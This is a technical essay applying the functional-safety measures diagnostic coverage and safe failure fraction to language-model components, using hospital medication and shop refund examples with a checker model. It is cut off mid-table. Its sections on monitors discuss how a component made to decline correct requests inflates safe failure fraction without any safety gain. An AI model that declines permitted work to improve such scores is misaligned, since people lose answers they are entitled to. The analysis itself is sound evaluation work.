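# Diagnostic coverage and safe failure fraction for language-model components

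## How functional safety classifies failures and rates diagnostics

Diagnostic coverage (DC) is the share of a component's dangerous failures that automatic tests detect. Safe failure fraction (SFF) is the share of all its failures that are either safe or detected. Both measures belong to functional safety, the branch of engineering that deals with equipment meant to prevent harm, such as a sensor that detects excess pressure, the controller that reads the sensor, and the valve that shuts off the flow. Engineers developed the measures for hardware that wears out and breaks. A language model does neither, and its typical failure is a fluent wrong answer, so it helps to know exactly what the terms mean for hardware before applying them to language models.

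### The standard and its levels

The terms come from IEC 61508, a seven-part standard that the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published in 1998, with a second edition in 2010. The standard is generic, and industries have derived their own from it, such as IEC 61511 for process plants and IEC 62061 for machinery. IEC 61508 starts from risk reduction. Part 4 of the second edition, *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (IEC, 2010), defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, and safety as freedom from unacceptable risk. This assumes that zero risk does not exist, as *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety* (Ladkin, 2008) points out. Where the risk from a machine or plant is too high, the designer adds a safety function to reduce it.

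A safety function is an action that brings equipment to a safe state, or keeps it there, to protect against one particular hazard. A typical one is closing the inlet valve when vessel pressure passes 50 bar. In the lecture slides *Reliability of Safety Systems*, Rausand divides the system that carries out such a function into detectors, a logic solver (usually a computer) and actuating items such as valves or brakes. The system must act when the hazard arises and must not act otherwise. An occasion on which it must act is called a demand.

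A safety integrity level (SIL) specifies how dependable a safety function has to be, from SIL 1 to SIL 4, the strictest. For functions needed once a year or less, the level corresponds to the average probability that the function fails when needed. For functions in frequent or continuous use, it corresponds to the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

| Level | Average probability of failure on demand | Dangerous failures per hour (frequent or continuous use) |
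|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |

A SIL applies to a whole safety function, from sensor to valve. A manufacturer that advertises a "SIL 2 transmitter" means that the transmitter is good enough to use in a SIL 2 function.

### Safe, dangerous, detected, undetected

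In Ladkin's car example, brakes that do not work when the driver presses the pedal are a danger, while an engine that cuts out on starting is a nuisance. Under the more exact 2010 definitions, a failure is dangerous if it stops the safety function from operating when needed or makes correct operation less likely. A failure is safe if it activates the safety function without cause or makes such a false activation more likely. For example, a pressure sensor that wrongly reads high and shuts down the plant has failed safely, however much the lost production costs.

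The first edition counted as safe any failure without the potential to put the safety system in a hazardous or non-functioning state, and Rausand's slides still use that wording. The chipmaker Analog Devices explains in *Safe vs Dangerous* that since 2010 a failure has counted as safe only if it trips the system or makes a trip more likely. Two further categories cover the other failures that the first edition counted as safe. "No effect" failures occur in an element that plays a part in the safety function but do not directly affect the function, and "no part" failures occur in components that play no part in it. Neither category counts in the SFF calculation. The terminology is still not fully settled. In *IEC 61508 2010 Definitions Regarding Minimum Hardware Fault Tolerance*, the consultancy exida complains that the definitions lack clarity and proposes its own, with a separate category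 for "annunciation" failures. These leave the safety function itself unaffected and are usually faults in the diagnostic circuit.

The other division is between detected and undetected failures. A failure counts as detected for DC if an automatic diagnostic test reports it while the equipment is running. Rausand describes two main techniques. A reference diagnostic checks one circuit against known characteristics such as voltage, timing or temperature, and a comparison diagnostic checks two or more units against each other. Failures that somebody happens to notice, or that a technician finds in a proof test (a periodic inspection that exercises the equipment to find hidden faults), do not count as detected.

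Engineers give each class of failure a rate, written λ (lambda), in failures per hour:

- λS: safe failures
- λDD: dangerous failures that the diagnostics detect
- λDU: dangerous failures that the diagnostics miss

The two measures follow:

DC = λDD / (λDD + λDU)

SFF = (λS + λDD) / (λS + λDD + λDU)

SFF depends heavily on safe failures, which DC ignores. If s is the share of failures that are safe, then SFF = s + (1 − s) × DC. SFF can therefore never be lower than DC, and a component with poor diagnostics can reach a respectable SFF if enough of its failures are safe. This is one reason engineers criticise SFF.

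### A pressure transmitter, worked through

*SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group called The 61508 Association, gives real failure rates for a pressure transmitter: λS = 500, λDD = 800 and λDU = 500 failures per billion hours. The table below splits these totals into failure modes. The split is invented for illustration and assumes that the transmitter guards against excessive pressure.

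| Failure mode | Effect | Diagnostic | Rate per billion hours | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading jumps high | Plant shuts down without cause | None needed | 500 | λS |
| Signal drops below the valid range | High pressure goes unseen | Range check in the controller | 600 | λDD |
| Processor or memory fault | Reading is arbitrary | Self-test | 200 | λDD |
| Reading freezes at a normal value | High pressure goes unseen | None | 300 | λDU |
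| Reading drifts slowly low | Shutdown comes too late | None | 200 | λDU |

DC is 800 / 1,300, or 62%. SFF is 1,300 / 1,800, or 72%. Suppose the transmitter also had a local display that failed 400 times per billion hours and played no part in the safety function. The first edition counted those failures as safe, which would raise SFF to 77%. The second edition excludes them, so SFF stays at 72%.

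What a missed failure costs becomes clear in the probability of failure on demand. A detected failure lasts only until someone repairs it, say eight hours. An undetected one waits for the next proof test, which with yearly testing means half a year on average. In the Association's formula for a single channel, the transmitter's probability of failure on demand is roughly

λDU × (4,380 + 8 hours) + λDD × 8 hours ≈ 0.0022.

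Detected failures are more frequent than undetected ones but contribute only about 0.3% of that total, so the result depends almost entirely on λDU, the rate of dangerous failures that diagnostics miss. The result would be 0.0057 with no diagnostics and 0.0006 with 90% coverage.

Redundancy also lowers the probability of failure on demand, but shared causes of failure limit the benefit. The Association's example has three transmitters and acts when two of them agree. The group's probability of failure on demand is 0.00024, about a ninth of that for a single transmitter. It would be far lower if the three failed independently, but the example assumes that 10% of failures affect all three at once, from a shared cause such as a blocked line or a calibration error. These common cause failures account for more than nine tenths of the group's probability of failure.

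Proof tests can also miss faults. The complete function in the example, with its logic solver and two shut-off valves, fails once in 777 demands if every yearly test finds every hidden fault. When the Association assumed that tests find 85% of hidden faults in the valves and 90% in the transmitters, and also made a larger allowance for common causes, the figure worsened to once in 295.

### The bands and the limit on SIL

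Claiming a SIL requires a low calculated probability of failure, but the calculation may be wrong, so Part 2 of the standard also limits the claim according to how the hardware is built. The limit depends on SFF, on hardware fault tolerance and on whether the element is type A or type B. A hardware fault tolerance of N means the function survives N faults but might not survive N + 1. For example, a single transmitter has a tolerance of 0, and a set of three transmitters of which two must agree has a tolerance of 1.

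An element is type A if the failure modes of all its components are well defined, engineers can completely determine how it behaves when faulty, and there is enough dependable data to support the claimed failure rates. Otherwise, it is type B. Simple valves and relays are usually type A, while anything with a microprocessor is usually type B.

The table below shows the highest SIL that a designer may claim under the 2010 edition. The three columns in each half are for fault tolerances of 0, 1 and 2.

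| SFF | Type A: 0 | 1 | 2 | Type B: 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | None | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
| 99% and above | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 4 |

The stricter treatment of type B makes sense because SFF is calculated from a list of failure modes. A mode that nobody thought of appears in neither the numerator nor the denominator, so if that mode is dangerous and undetected, the true SFF is lower than the calculated one. The less complete the list is likely to be, the less reliable the calculated SFF is. A component with poorly known failure modes therefore needs either a higher SFF or more redundancy to support the same claim, and with an SFF below 60% it cannot support any claim without redundancy.

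The transmitter's failure probability of 0.0022 falls in the SIL 2 range, but the table limits a single transmitter to SIL 1, because a modern transmitter contains a processor, which makes it type B, and its SFF is 72%. Three transmitters with two-out-of-three voting support SIL 2. A shut-off valve from the same Association example has λS = 2,000, λDD = 300 and λDU = 1,500 per billion hours. Its diagnostics catch 17% of dangerous failures, but more than half of its failures are safe, so its SFF is 61%. Because the valve is type A, this table alone would allow a single valve at SIL 2, one level higher than the transmitter, even though the transmitter has much better diagnostics.

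This way of limiting the claim is Route 1H in the standard. The 2010 edition also offers Route 2H, which does not use SFF and relies instead on failure data from the field, at a stated level of statistical confidence.

### Where the coverage figures come from

In practice, engineers calculate DC and SFF using a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis (FMEDA). The illustrative transmitter table above is a small example of an FMEDA. The full worksheet that Rausand reproduces has a row for each way each component can fail, with columns for the component's function, the failure's cause, effect, criticality and rate, and which diagnostic, if any, can detect it. The analyst divides each row's rate among the safe and dangerous, detected and undetected columns, then adds up each column to get the λ values for the whole element. The rates come from handbooks, manufacturers' data or field records.

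It is hard to decide how much of a failure rate to credit to a diagnostic, because few diagnostics catch every instance of a failure mode. If a self-test catches 90% of the memory faults that occur at 200 per billion hours, 180 go into λDD and 20 into λDU. Engineers commonly take the percentage from the tables in Annex A of Part 2, which grade diagnostic techniques by the highest coverage one may claim for them: low (60%), medium (90%) or high (99%). For read-only memory, a modified checksum is rated low, an 8-bit signature medium and a 16-bit signature high. Similar tables cover processing units, data paths, clocks, power supplies, sensors and actuators. An annex of Part 6 gives a worked example of the whole calculation.

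Each level of coverage in the tables presupposes a list of faults that the diagnostic has to deal with, and higher levels require longer lists. For memory, the list for low coverage need only include bits stuck at one value, while the list for high coverage must also include addressing faults and transient errors. A diagnostic that runs too rarely to act before harm occurs gets no credit.

A coverage figure in a hardware safety case is therefore often a committee's judgement about a technique, applied to an analyst's list of failure modes and weighted by rates from a database, rather than a measured frequency. This works tolerably well for memory chips, whose failure modes engineers have studied for decades. Even so, *Reliability Prediction Method for Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Lundteigen and colleagues, 2009), a handbook widely used in the Norwegian oil industry, warns that uncritical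 analysis can produce extremely good but highly unrealistic figures, depending on the assumptions and input data.

The standard separates random hardware failures from systematic failures. Random hardware failures arise from ageing or stress at unpredictable times. Systematic failures follow deterministically from a cause such as a specification mistake or a software bug, and only a change to the design or the process removes them. DC and SFF apply only to random hardware failures. The probability of systematic failures, in IEC's words, "cannot in general be quantified", and developers have to control them through prescribed working methods. It is therefore open to dispute whether the two measures suit a language model at all.

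### The third edition

The 2010 edition is still in force but will probably be replaced soon. IEC circulated drafts of a third edition for comment and voting in February 2025. Voting on the final texts of IEC's new Part 1 (2026) and Part 2 (2026) closed on 13 November 2026, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists early 2027 as the expected publication date.

The new edition appears to treat DC and SFF much as the previous one did. IEC's draft of Part 2 (2025) keeps the separate SIL tables for type A and type B elements, the tables of diagnostic techniques, and the annex on calculating DC and SFF. It adds requirements on diagnostic functions and on common cause failures.

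The change in scope matters more here. IEC's draft of Part 1 (2025) addresses artificial intelligence, which it sorts into three technology classes from a 2024 technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469. Roughly, developers can bring class I technology into line with existing safety standards, class II requires additional methods, and no adequate methods are yet known for class III. The draft applies to class I algorithms and, together with the requirements of a companion specification, to class II algorithms. It mentions class III only in a note, which allows SILs for the hardware that runs such algorithms. A general-purpose language model would probably fall in class III, in which case the third edition will allow a SIL for the processor that runs the model but not for the model's answers.

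### A wrong answer in the right format

A language-model component is a language model together with its prompt, tools and settings, used as one part of a larger system. A hypothetical hospital uses one to read discharge letters and update patients' medication records. Each letter is a demand on the component. One letter reports that a blood test was too high and that the doctor has cut the patient's warfarin, a blood thinner, from 5 mg a day to 3 mg. The component returns a record that lists the drug as warfarin, the dose as 5 mg and the frequency as once daily, and adds a sentence saying that the patient's treatment is unchanged.

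The record passes every format check. The software can parse it, no field is empty, warfarin is in the hospital's drug list, 5 mg is an ordinary dose, and "once daily" is a permitted frequency. The sentence is fluent and contains no hedging. Yet a patient who takes the recorded dose may bleed. This is a semantic error, an output that is well formed but wrong in content, so no exception or format check reveals it. The identical record would be correct for another patient, so a person or program has to compare it with the letter to find the error.

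A language-model component typically fails by producing output that looks valid but is wrong. The closest hardware equivalent is a transmitter that freezes at a normal reading, so that its signal stays valid and within range but no longer reflects the quantity being measured. This is only one of the transmitter's several failure modes, and an analyst can look up its rate.

The rest of the vocabulary carries over, at least in outline. A safe failure occurs when the component declines a letter it should have handled and passes it to a pharmacist. The wrong warfarin dose is a dangerous failure, because a nurse or another program would act on it. A checker is anything that inspects the output and can raise an alarm, including a rule, a test, a second model or a person. The dangerous failure is detected if a checker compares the record with the letter and stops the record, and undetected if the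 record goes through. The hospital's format checks may well catch every garbled record, but their diagnostic coverage of semantic errors is zero by definition.

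## What the measures mean for a language-model component

A hypothetical online shop uses a language-model component to decide refund requests. The component reads the customer's message, the order record and the refund policy, then pays an amount, refuses, or passes the request to an employee without deciding. A second model, the checker, compares each decision with the order and the policy, and can hold a decision for review before the shop pays any money.

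Of 10,000 requests, the component handles 9,200 correctly, declines 300 that it should have decided, and decides 500 wrongly. The checker flags 350 of the wrong decisions and 460 of the correct ones. Assume for now that an auditor has reviewed every request and knows which decisions were right.

### From failures per hour to failures per demand

Engineers count hardware failures per hour because hardware ages even when nobody uses it. A language model produces a wrong answer only when someone asks it something, so its failures per hour would mostly reflect how busy the shop was. It is better to count failures per demand, which here means per refund request. The failure rates λS, λDD and λDU then become the probabilities per demand pS, pDD and pDU. The formulas for DC and SFF keep their form because both are ratios and the unit cancels. A third measure, the residual dangerous failure rate,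 is pDU, the probability per demand of a dangerous failure that the checker misses.

| Outcome | In the refund example | Requests | Per demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right decision, or a request that policy reserves for an employee and the component hands over | 9,200 | 92% |
| Safe failure | Component declines a request it should have decided | 300 | 3% |
| Dangerous, detected | Wrong decision, flagged | 350 | 3.5% |
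| Dangerous, undetected | Wrong decision, not flagged | 150 | 1.5% |

DC is 350 / 500, or 70%. SFF is 650 / 800, or 81%. The residual dangerous failure rate is 150 / 10,000, or 1.5%.

The shop cannot describe its 1.5% rate of undetected wrong decisions as safety integrity level (SIL) 1. The SIL 1 range of 1% to 10% applies only to functions needed once a year or less. For functions in frequent use, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours. If the 10,000 requests arrive over a 30-day month, an undetected wrong decision occurs about every five hours. The shop may still reasonably accept this rate, because wrong refunds are much less serious than the accidents the standard is meant to prevent.

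### One response, one step or one task

These figures depend on choices the shop has to make before it counts anything, such as what to count as a demand. The example counts whole requests, from the customer's message to the final decision, but the component may take ten steps to handle a request, such as finding the order, reading the policy and working out the amount. If each step has a 0.5% chance of an undetected dangerous error, and the errors are independent and never corrected later, then 4.9% of requests contain at least one. The shop could truthfully report either 0.5% per step or 4.9% per request.

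DC also depends on the unit used to count failures. Suppose the component makes two errors, in separate steps of one request, and the checker catches one of them. DC is 50% if failures are counted by step. If they are counted by request, DC is 100% when the alarm stops the whole request, but 0% when an employee corrects only the flagged step and lets the rest proceed. An error that the component corrects in a later step is a failure by step but not by request. For most purposes the best unit is the smallest piece of work whose result somebody acts on. For the shop that is the decision, and for an agent that changes records as it works it may be each change.

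The same request can also have different results on different runs. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) have agents repeat each task several times and score how consistent the outcomes are. A task scores 1 if the agent completes it every time or never, and 0 if the agent completes it half the time. A failure probability per demand is so an average over both the requests that arrive and the component's possible runs on each. If the shop's software automatically retries after an error, the shop also needs a rule for whether the original attempt and the retry count as one demand or two.

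### Which wrong outputs are dangerous

The example treats all 500 wrong decisions as dangerous, but they might consist of 300 refunds the shop should not have paid and 200 it should have paid but refused. Suppose the checker catches 270 of the wrong payments and 80 of the wrong refusals. A finance department that worries only about lost money would calculate a DC of 90% and a residual rate of 0.3%. For the same component and checker, a consumer regulator that cares only about wrong refusals would calculate a DC of 40% and a residual rate of 1.2%.

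Hardware engineers face the same problem. Hauge and colleagues give the example of a valve actuator that loses its hydraulic supply. The failure is dangerous if the valve needs hydraulic power to perform its safety function, and safe if losing power triggers that function. Nobody can classify a failure without knowing what the system is meant to prevent, so a DC figure for a general-purpose model means little without a stated use.

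Errors also differ in severity, which DC does not measure. If the 350 wrong decisions that the checker catches involve $20 each and the 150 that it misses involve $200 each, the checker catches 70% of the errors, but those errors account for only 19% of the money at stake. Rabanser and colleagues include severity in their safety score by giving each rule violation a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1 and multiplying the probability of a violation by the average severity. They keep this score out of their overall reliability figure because averaging could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the remaining 1%.

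### When declining is a safe failure

For the refund component, the nearest equivalent of a safe hardware failure is a needless referral, in which no money moves and an employee decides instead. Counting such referrals as safe failures assumes that the employee decides in time.

The hardware rules contain a similar condition for detected failures. Lundteigen (2026) explains in *Functional Safety*, lecture material for engineering students, that a detected dangerous failure counts towards SFF only if it forces the equipment into the safe state or if someone resolves it quickly compared with the time available. Under this rule, the shop may count its 350 flagged decisions as detected only because it holds the money until someone has reviewed them. If payments went out instantly, decisions flagged by an audit the next morning would not count as detected.

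Declining becomes dangerous when someone needed an answer and nobody else supplies it. If the hospital component that reads discharge letters declines one that cuts a patient's warfarin dose, the failure is safe as long as a pharmacist reads the letter that afternoon. If the letter waits over a weekend, the record still shows the old 5 mg dose and the patient keeps taking too much, just as if the component had copied the wrong dose. Some jobs have no safe way to decline unless a person is standing by. For example, a component that picks out emergencies from incoming messages does harm if it leaves an urgent one unanswered.

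The shop can include unhandled referrals in its count. Suppose 60 of the 300 declined requests went unanswered until after a legal deadline. They count as dangerous and undetected because no one acted on the referrals in time, even though the component openly declined the requests. DC falls from 70% to 62.5%, SFF falls from 81% to 74%, and the residual rate rises from 1.5% to 2.1%. If nobody handled any of the 300, DC and SFF would both be 44%, since they are equal when a component has no safe failures.

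Even a truly safe failure has drawbacks. Hauge and colleagues point out that a needless shutdown of an oil or gas plant stops production, may cause emissions from flaring, and requires a restart, which has its own hazards. In the shop, needless referrals take up employees' time and keep customers waiting, and a long queue makes missed deadlines more likely.

### How SFF can rise without any gain in safety

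Now suppose the shop tells the component to be more cautious, and it declines 1,000 requests that it used to decide correctly. It still makes the same 500 wrong decisions, and the checker still misses 150 of them, but SFF rises to 1,650 / 1,800, or 92%. For a type B element without redundancy, passing 90% raises the highest level the standard's table allows from SIL 1 to SIL 2. The table below compares this change with two others.

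| Case | Correct | Declined | Wrong, caught | Wrong, missed | DC | SFF | Residual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9,200 | 300 | 350 | 150 | 70% | 81% | 1.5% |
| Declines 1,000 it used to get right | 8,200 | 1,300 | 350 | 150 | 70% | 92% | 1.5% |
| Declines 200 it used to get wrong | 9,200 | 500 | 210 | 90 | 70% | 89% | 0.9% |
| Makes 1,000 new errors, all caught | 8,200 | 300 | 1,350 | 150 | 90% | 92% | 1.5% |

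Hardware has the same weakness. Lundteigen and Rausand (2006), in *Assessment of Hardware Safety Integrity Requirements*, pointed out that a designer could raise SFF by increasing the rate of safe failures or by adding features unrelated to the safety function. The 2010 edition of the standard excludes "no part" and "no effect" failures, which rules out the second method but not the first. The shop's 1,000 extra referrals would still count as safe failures because each one leads to the safe state.

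Lundteigen and Rausand suggested replacing SFF with a "diagnostic failure fraction", which divides the detected dangerous failures by all failures, so that more safe failures lower the score. The component's score would fall from 44% to 19% after the 1,000 extra referrals. But it would rise from 44% to 75% in the last row of the table, where the component makes 1,000 new errors, say refunds larger than the purchase price, and a simple rule catches them all. DC has the same weakness. It rises from 70% to 90% in that case, although the same 150 errors get through.

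Something similar happens when engineers combine hardware parts. Analog Devices' *Understanding Safe Failure Fraction* describes a temperature sensor that fails 400 times per billion hours, connected to a converter that fails 66 times. If diagnostics catch 99% of the sensor's failures, the pair has an SFF of about 85%, even if every converter failure is dangerous and undetected. The article describes this as bad practice, though the standard permits it.

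The underlying problem is that both measures are relative. Analog Devices' *I Think I Might Be Losing My Faith in SFF* compares a well-made device that has no diagnostics and fails dangerously 50 times per billion hours with a cheap one that fails dangerously 5,000 times but has diagnostics that catch 99% of those failures. Each leaves 50 undetected dangerous failures, but the standard's table favours the cheap one. When the author asked on LinkedIn which design people preferred, the 58 votes split evenly. Of the ten voters from the IEC working group responsible for the standard, seven chose the reliable device, which has an SFF of zero.

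Other researchers have gone further and recommended dropping SFF. Yoshimura and Sato (2008), in *Safety Achieved by the Safe Failure Fraction (SFF) in IEC 61508*, modelled how the SFF limits affect the rate of hazardous events. They found that the limits had negligible benefit in some cases and did non-negligible harm in others, and recommended suspending them. Lundteigen and Rausand (2009), in *Architectural constraints in IEC 61508*, called SFF "an unnecessary concept", though they thought some requirement for redundancy might still be needed to compensate for systematic failures.

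Safe failures in hardware can help reveal hidden faults. When a shut-off valve closes without cause, technicians inspect it and may find a dangerous fault that would otherwise have stayed hidden until the next test. A master's thesis, *Effect of Safe Failures on the Reliability of Safety Instrumented Systems* (2008), modelled this effect and found it significant only when the dangerous failure rate is high. It concluded that safe failures do not justify less redundancy. The benefit is likely to be even smaller for a language model, because the undetected errors concern other requests. An employee who handles a declined request has little reason to look at the 150 wrong decisions that went through, though the request may occasionally expose a shared cause, such as a badly worded policy.

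### The case for SFF, and the route without it

SFF has a reasonable purpose as a safeguard against uncertain failure data, and Lundteigen compares the limits based on it to brake pads. An engineer who increasingly doubted SFF still concluded that it might be a good compromise, because simple rules cannot cover every case.

SFF also rises when a component becomes safer by declining requests it would otherwise decide wrongly. In the third row of the table, the component declines 200 such requests, and the undetected errors fall from 150 to 90. SFF rises to 89%, but DC stays at 70% because it measures only the share of errors that the checker catches, and that share has not changed.

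The argument from uncertainty is weaker for a language-model component. A hardware engineer often takes the failure rates from a database and judges the diagnostics separately, so SFF offers some protection if the database is wrong. The shop gets both SFF and the residual rate from the same audited requests, so if the audit overlooks a kind of error, both figures will be too favourable. Unlike the residual rate, SFF also cannot distinguish the useful referrals in the third row from the useless ones in the second.

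The standard's alternative, Route 2H, uses field data instead of SFF but still sets a minimum fault tolerance for each level: zero for SIL 1, one for SIL 3 and two for SIL 4. For SIL 2, the minimum is one if the function is in frequent use and zero otherwise. The field data must come from similar devices in similar conditions. Lundteigen notes that there is no agreed threshold for sufficient experience, but that exida suggests 30 million hours across at least ten applications, which would take 3.4 years with 1,000 devices in service.

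The process industries have largely moved to this approach. Wolters Kluwer's *Functional Safety* (2017), which summarises a paper by the engineer Mirek Generowicz, explains that the old rules in IEC 61511 were impractical for valves, whose most common failure is to stick in a dangerous position. A SIL 3 function generally needed three valves in series, but most plants installed two, so non-compliance was widespread. The 2016 edition of the standard aligned its requirements with Route 2H and, according to O'Reilly's *The 2016 Version of IEC 61511*, deleted the term "safe failure fraction".

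Route 2H suits a language-model component better in principle, because it relies on how often the component has failed in use. But a software upgrade can invalidate the field data, as Lundteigen warns even for ordinary devices. A company that changes its model or prompt every few months would have to keep restarting its data collection, although it would collect data much faster than the owner of a valve that closes once a year.

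### A close relative in question benchmarks

Some question-answering benchmarks already report a figure closely related to SFF. They let a model say that it does not know, and grade each response as correct, wrong or declined. Their "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct. Subtracting it from one gives the share of failures in which the model declined:

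1 − hallucination rate = declined / (declined + wrong)

One minus the hallucination rate is the SFF of a component without a checker, if every decline is safe and every wrong answer is dangerous. In the refund example, the hallucination rate is 500 / 800, or 62.5%, so the SFF without a checker is 37.5%. The checker catches 70% of the wrong answers, which raises the SFF to the 81% calculated earlier.

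The benchmark figure therefore has the same weakness as SFF. When the component declines 1,000 requests that it used to get right, its hallucination rate falls from 62.5% to 28%, although it gives as many wrong answers as before. Despite its name, the rate does not measure the chance that an answer is wrong, which rises from about 5% in the original example (500 of 9,700 decisions) to nearly 6% (500 of 8,700).

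Accuracy alone is no substitute, because two models that each answer 60% of questions correctly may fail in different ways. One might decline the remaining 40%, while the other answers them all wrongly. A score that adds a point for each correct answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer would distinguish the two models. The needless referrals would lower the refund component's score from 8,700 to 7,700. But this score assumes that one wrong answer cancels one correct answer, which may be far too lenient for drug doses and too strict for film recommendations.

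### Why false alarms need their own measure

DC, SFF and the residual rate all leave out the 460 correct decisions that the checker flagged. A checker that flagged everything would have a DC and an SFF of 100% and a residual rate of zero, but it would be useless because employees would have to review every decision themselves. The false alarm rate, the share of correct decisions that the checker flags, is 460 / 9,200, or 5%. At that rate, only 43% of the checker's 810 alarms are real.

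The share of alarms that are real falls as the component improves. If the component made 100 wrong decisions instead of 500, and the checker still caught 70% of wrong decisions and flagged 5% of correct ones, only about 13% of its alarms would be real. Lundteigen and Rausand's lecture slides, *Chapter 12. Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, list loss of confidence among the effects of false activations in hardware. The shop's employees could lose confidence in the checker in the same way. If they become used to false alarms and approve 35 of the 350 wrong decisions that the checker flags, the shop acts on 185 wrong decisions, while DC remains 70%.

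False alarms should also stay out of SFF, even though a needless shutdown counts as a safe failure in hardware. Including the 460 false alarms as safe failures would raise SFF from 81% to 88%. If the checker flagged twice as many correct decisions and caught no more errors, SFF counted this way would reach 91% and move into the next band. For hardware, Hauge and colleagues measure needless shutdowns separately, as a spurious trip rate.

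Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed a set of measures that covers both sides. They had in mind checkers for the perception models in drones and self-driving cars, which may, for example, fail to recognise a pedestrian. Each output gets two scores, one for how safe its expected consequences are and one for how well the system goes on to do its job. Averaged over the situations that the system meets, these scores give three measures:

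- Safety Gain: how much the checker improves the safety score
- Residual Hazard: how far the safety score with the checker falls short of that of a perfect model
- Availability Cost: how much the checker lowers the score for doing the job

In the simplest version, the safety score is 0 if a wrong output goes through unflagged and 1 otherwise. The refund checker then has a Safety Gain of 3.5% (350 of 10,000) and a Residual Hazard of 1.5%. They add up to 5%, the share of decisions that are wrong, and DC is the Safety Gain divided by that total. If each correct decision that the checker holds up counts as one unit, the Availability Cost is 4.6%.

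The 1,000 needless referrals also show up in these measures if the shop treats the instruction to be more cautious as part of the checker. Safety Gain and Residual Hazard do not change, but Availability Cost rises to about 14% because the shop loses 1,000 correct decisions to referrals and about 410 to false alarms.

The scores need not be 0 or 1. The shop could use the amount of money at risk, or give a low safety score to a request that misses its deadline because the checker delayed it. Guerin and colleagues consider this flexibility an advantage over earlier measures from research on selective prediction, which studies models that may decline to answer. Those measures cannot represent a needless rejection that itself reduces safety. (The same field uses "coverage" for the share of inputs that the system accepts, which is unrelated to diagnostic coverage.) However, someone has to choose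 the scores. Guerin and colleagues argue that every evaluation involves such choices anyway, usually unstated, and that the most common one in classification is to treat all errors as equally harmful.

They also warn that the results hold only for one model in one range of operating conditions. If the shop switches to a new model, or starts selling airline tickets as well as shoes, the checker's 70% may no longer apply, even if nobody has changed the checker.

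## Whether measures made for random hardware faults fit a language model

The figures for the refund component are based on the probability of a wrong decision, much as a transmitter's figures are based on its hourly rate of freezing. Many safety engineers would object because IEC 61508 uses DC and SFF only for random hardware failures, and a language model's errors are not random in the standard's sense.

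### The objection

According to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), IEC 61508 rests on a development process that finds and removes design errors and a probabilistic analysis of failures. The standard applies both to hardware, which can be badly designed and can also wear out, but applies only the development process to software. Part 3 lists techniques such as formal methods and coding standards, and gives a recommendation level for each one at each SIL. An assessor can accept a program built with the SIL 3 techniques for a SIL 3 function without assigning it a failure rate.

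A language model's errors look systematic, because they have definite causes in its design. If the hospital component reads "on alternate days" as "once daily", the cause lies in its training or its prompt, and every copy has had the fault since the first day. Replacing the component with another copy would therefore not correct the error, whereas replacing a frozen transmitter with an identical one restores the plant's measurement.

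Sampling can make a language model's design faults look like random hardware faults. The model usually picks each word at random according to calculated probabilities, so the component might misread the same letter on three runs out of ten. But the weights, prompt and settings determine that 30% error rate, which does not rise with age and is the same in every copy. The chance of error is therefore part of the design. *Responsible and Regulatory Conform Machine Learning for Medicine* (2021) likewise compares biased training data and fragile models to ordinary software bugs, though it adds that the standard does not explicitly classify machine-learning failures.

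Khlaaf (2023) goes further in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, arguing that measuring software safety through random failures is technically infeasible and does not help find the design problems behind the failures. The shop could not learn from a DC of 70%, for example, that most of the missed errors came from one badly worded clause in its returns policy. Hardware techniques also examine parts one at a time, so they miss failures that arise only when the parts work together.

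The standard's remedy for systematic failures does not fit a language model well either. Morikawa and Matsubara (2020), in *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components*, point out that a learned component can give wrong outputs even if its developers followed a reliable process perfectly. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2024), a technical report usually cited as TR 5469 and reissued unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gives some of the reasons. Training data replace a written specification, so there is no list of requirements to trace. Data added to reduce one risk can also change how the model behaves on others.

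### A fixed design can still fail unpredictably

Software reliability researchers replied, before language models existed, that failures can have a probability even though each one has a definite cause. Zhao (2026) restates the argument in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*. A fixed, deterministic program either always fails on a given input or never does, but nobody can predict when it will fail in use, because the assessor does not know which inputs trigger the faults or which inputs will arrive.

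The probability of failure depends on how often people trigger the faults, not on how many faults there are. Zhao cites a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure about once in 5,000 years on average. Removing 100 such faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, while removing one fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten in the same period.

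For a component that responds to separate demands, the probability of dangerous failure on demand (PFD) is a weighted sum:

PFD = Σ P(x) × F(x)

The sum runs over all possible demands x. P(x) is the probability of demand x, and these probabilities make up the operational profile. F(x) is 1 if the component fails dangerously on x, and 0 otherwise. If the component samples its outputs, F(x) is instead the probability of a dangerous output on x, such as 0.3 for the letter above.

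The table below applies the formula to the hospital component in two departments, with invented figures and the letters grouped into three kinds.

| Kind of letter | Share on a general ward | Share in a blood-thinner clinic | Dangerous errors | Errors the checker catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medication unchanged | 70% | 20% | 0.1% | 90% |
| Dose changed | 25% | 60% | 2% | 90% |
| Drug stopped or replaced | 5% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

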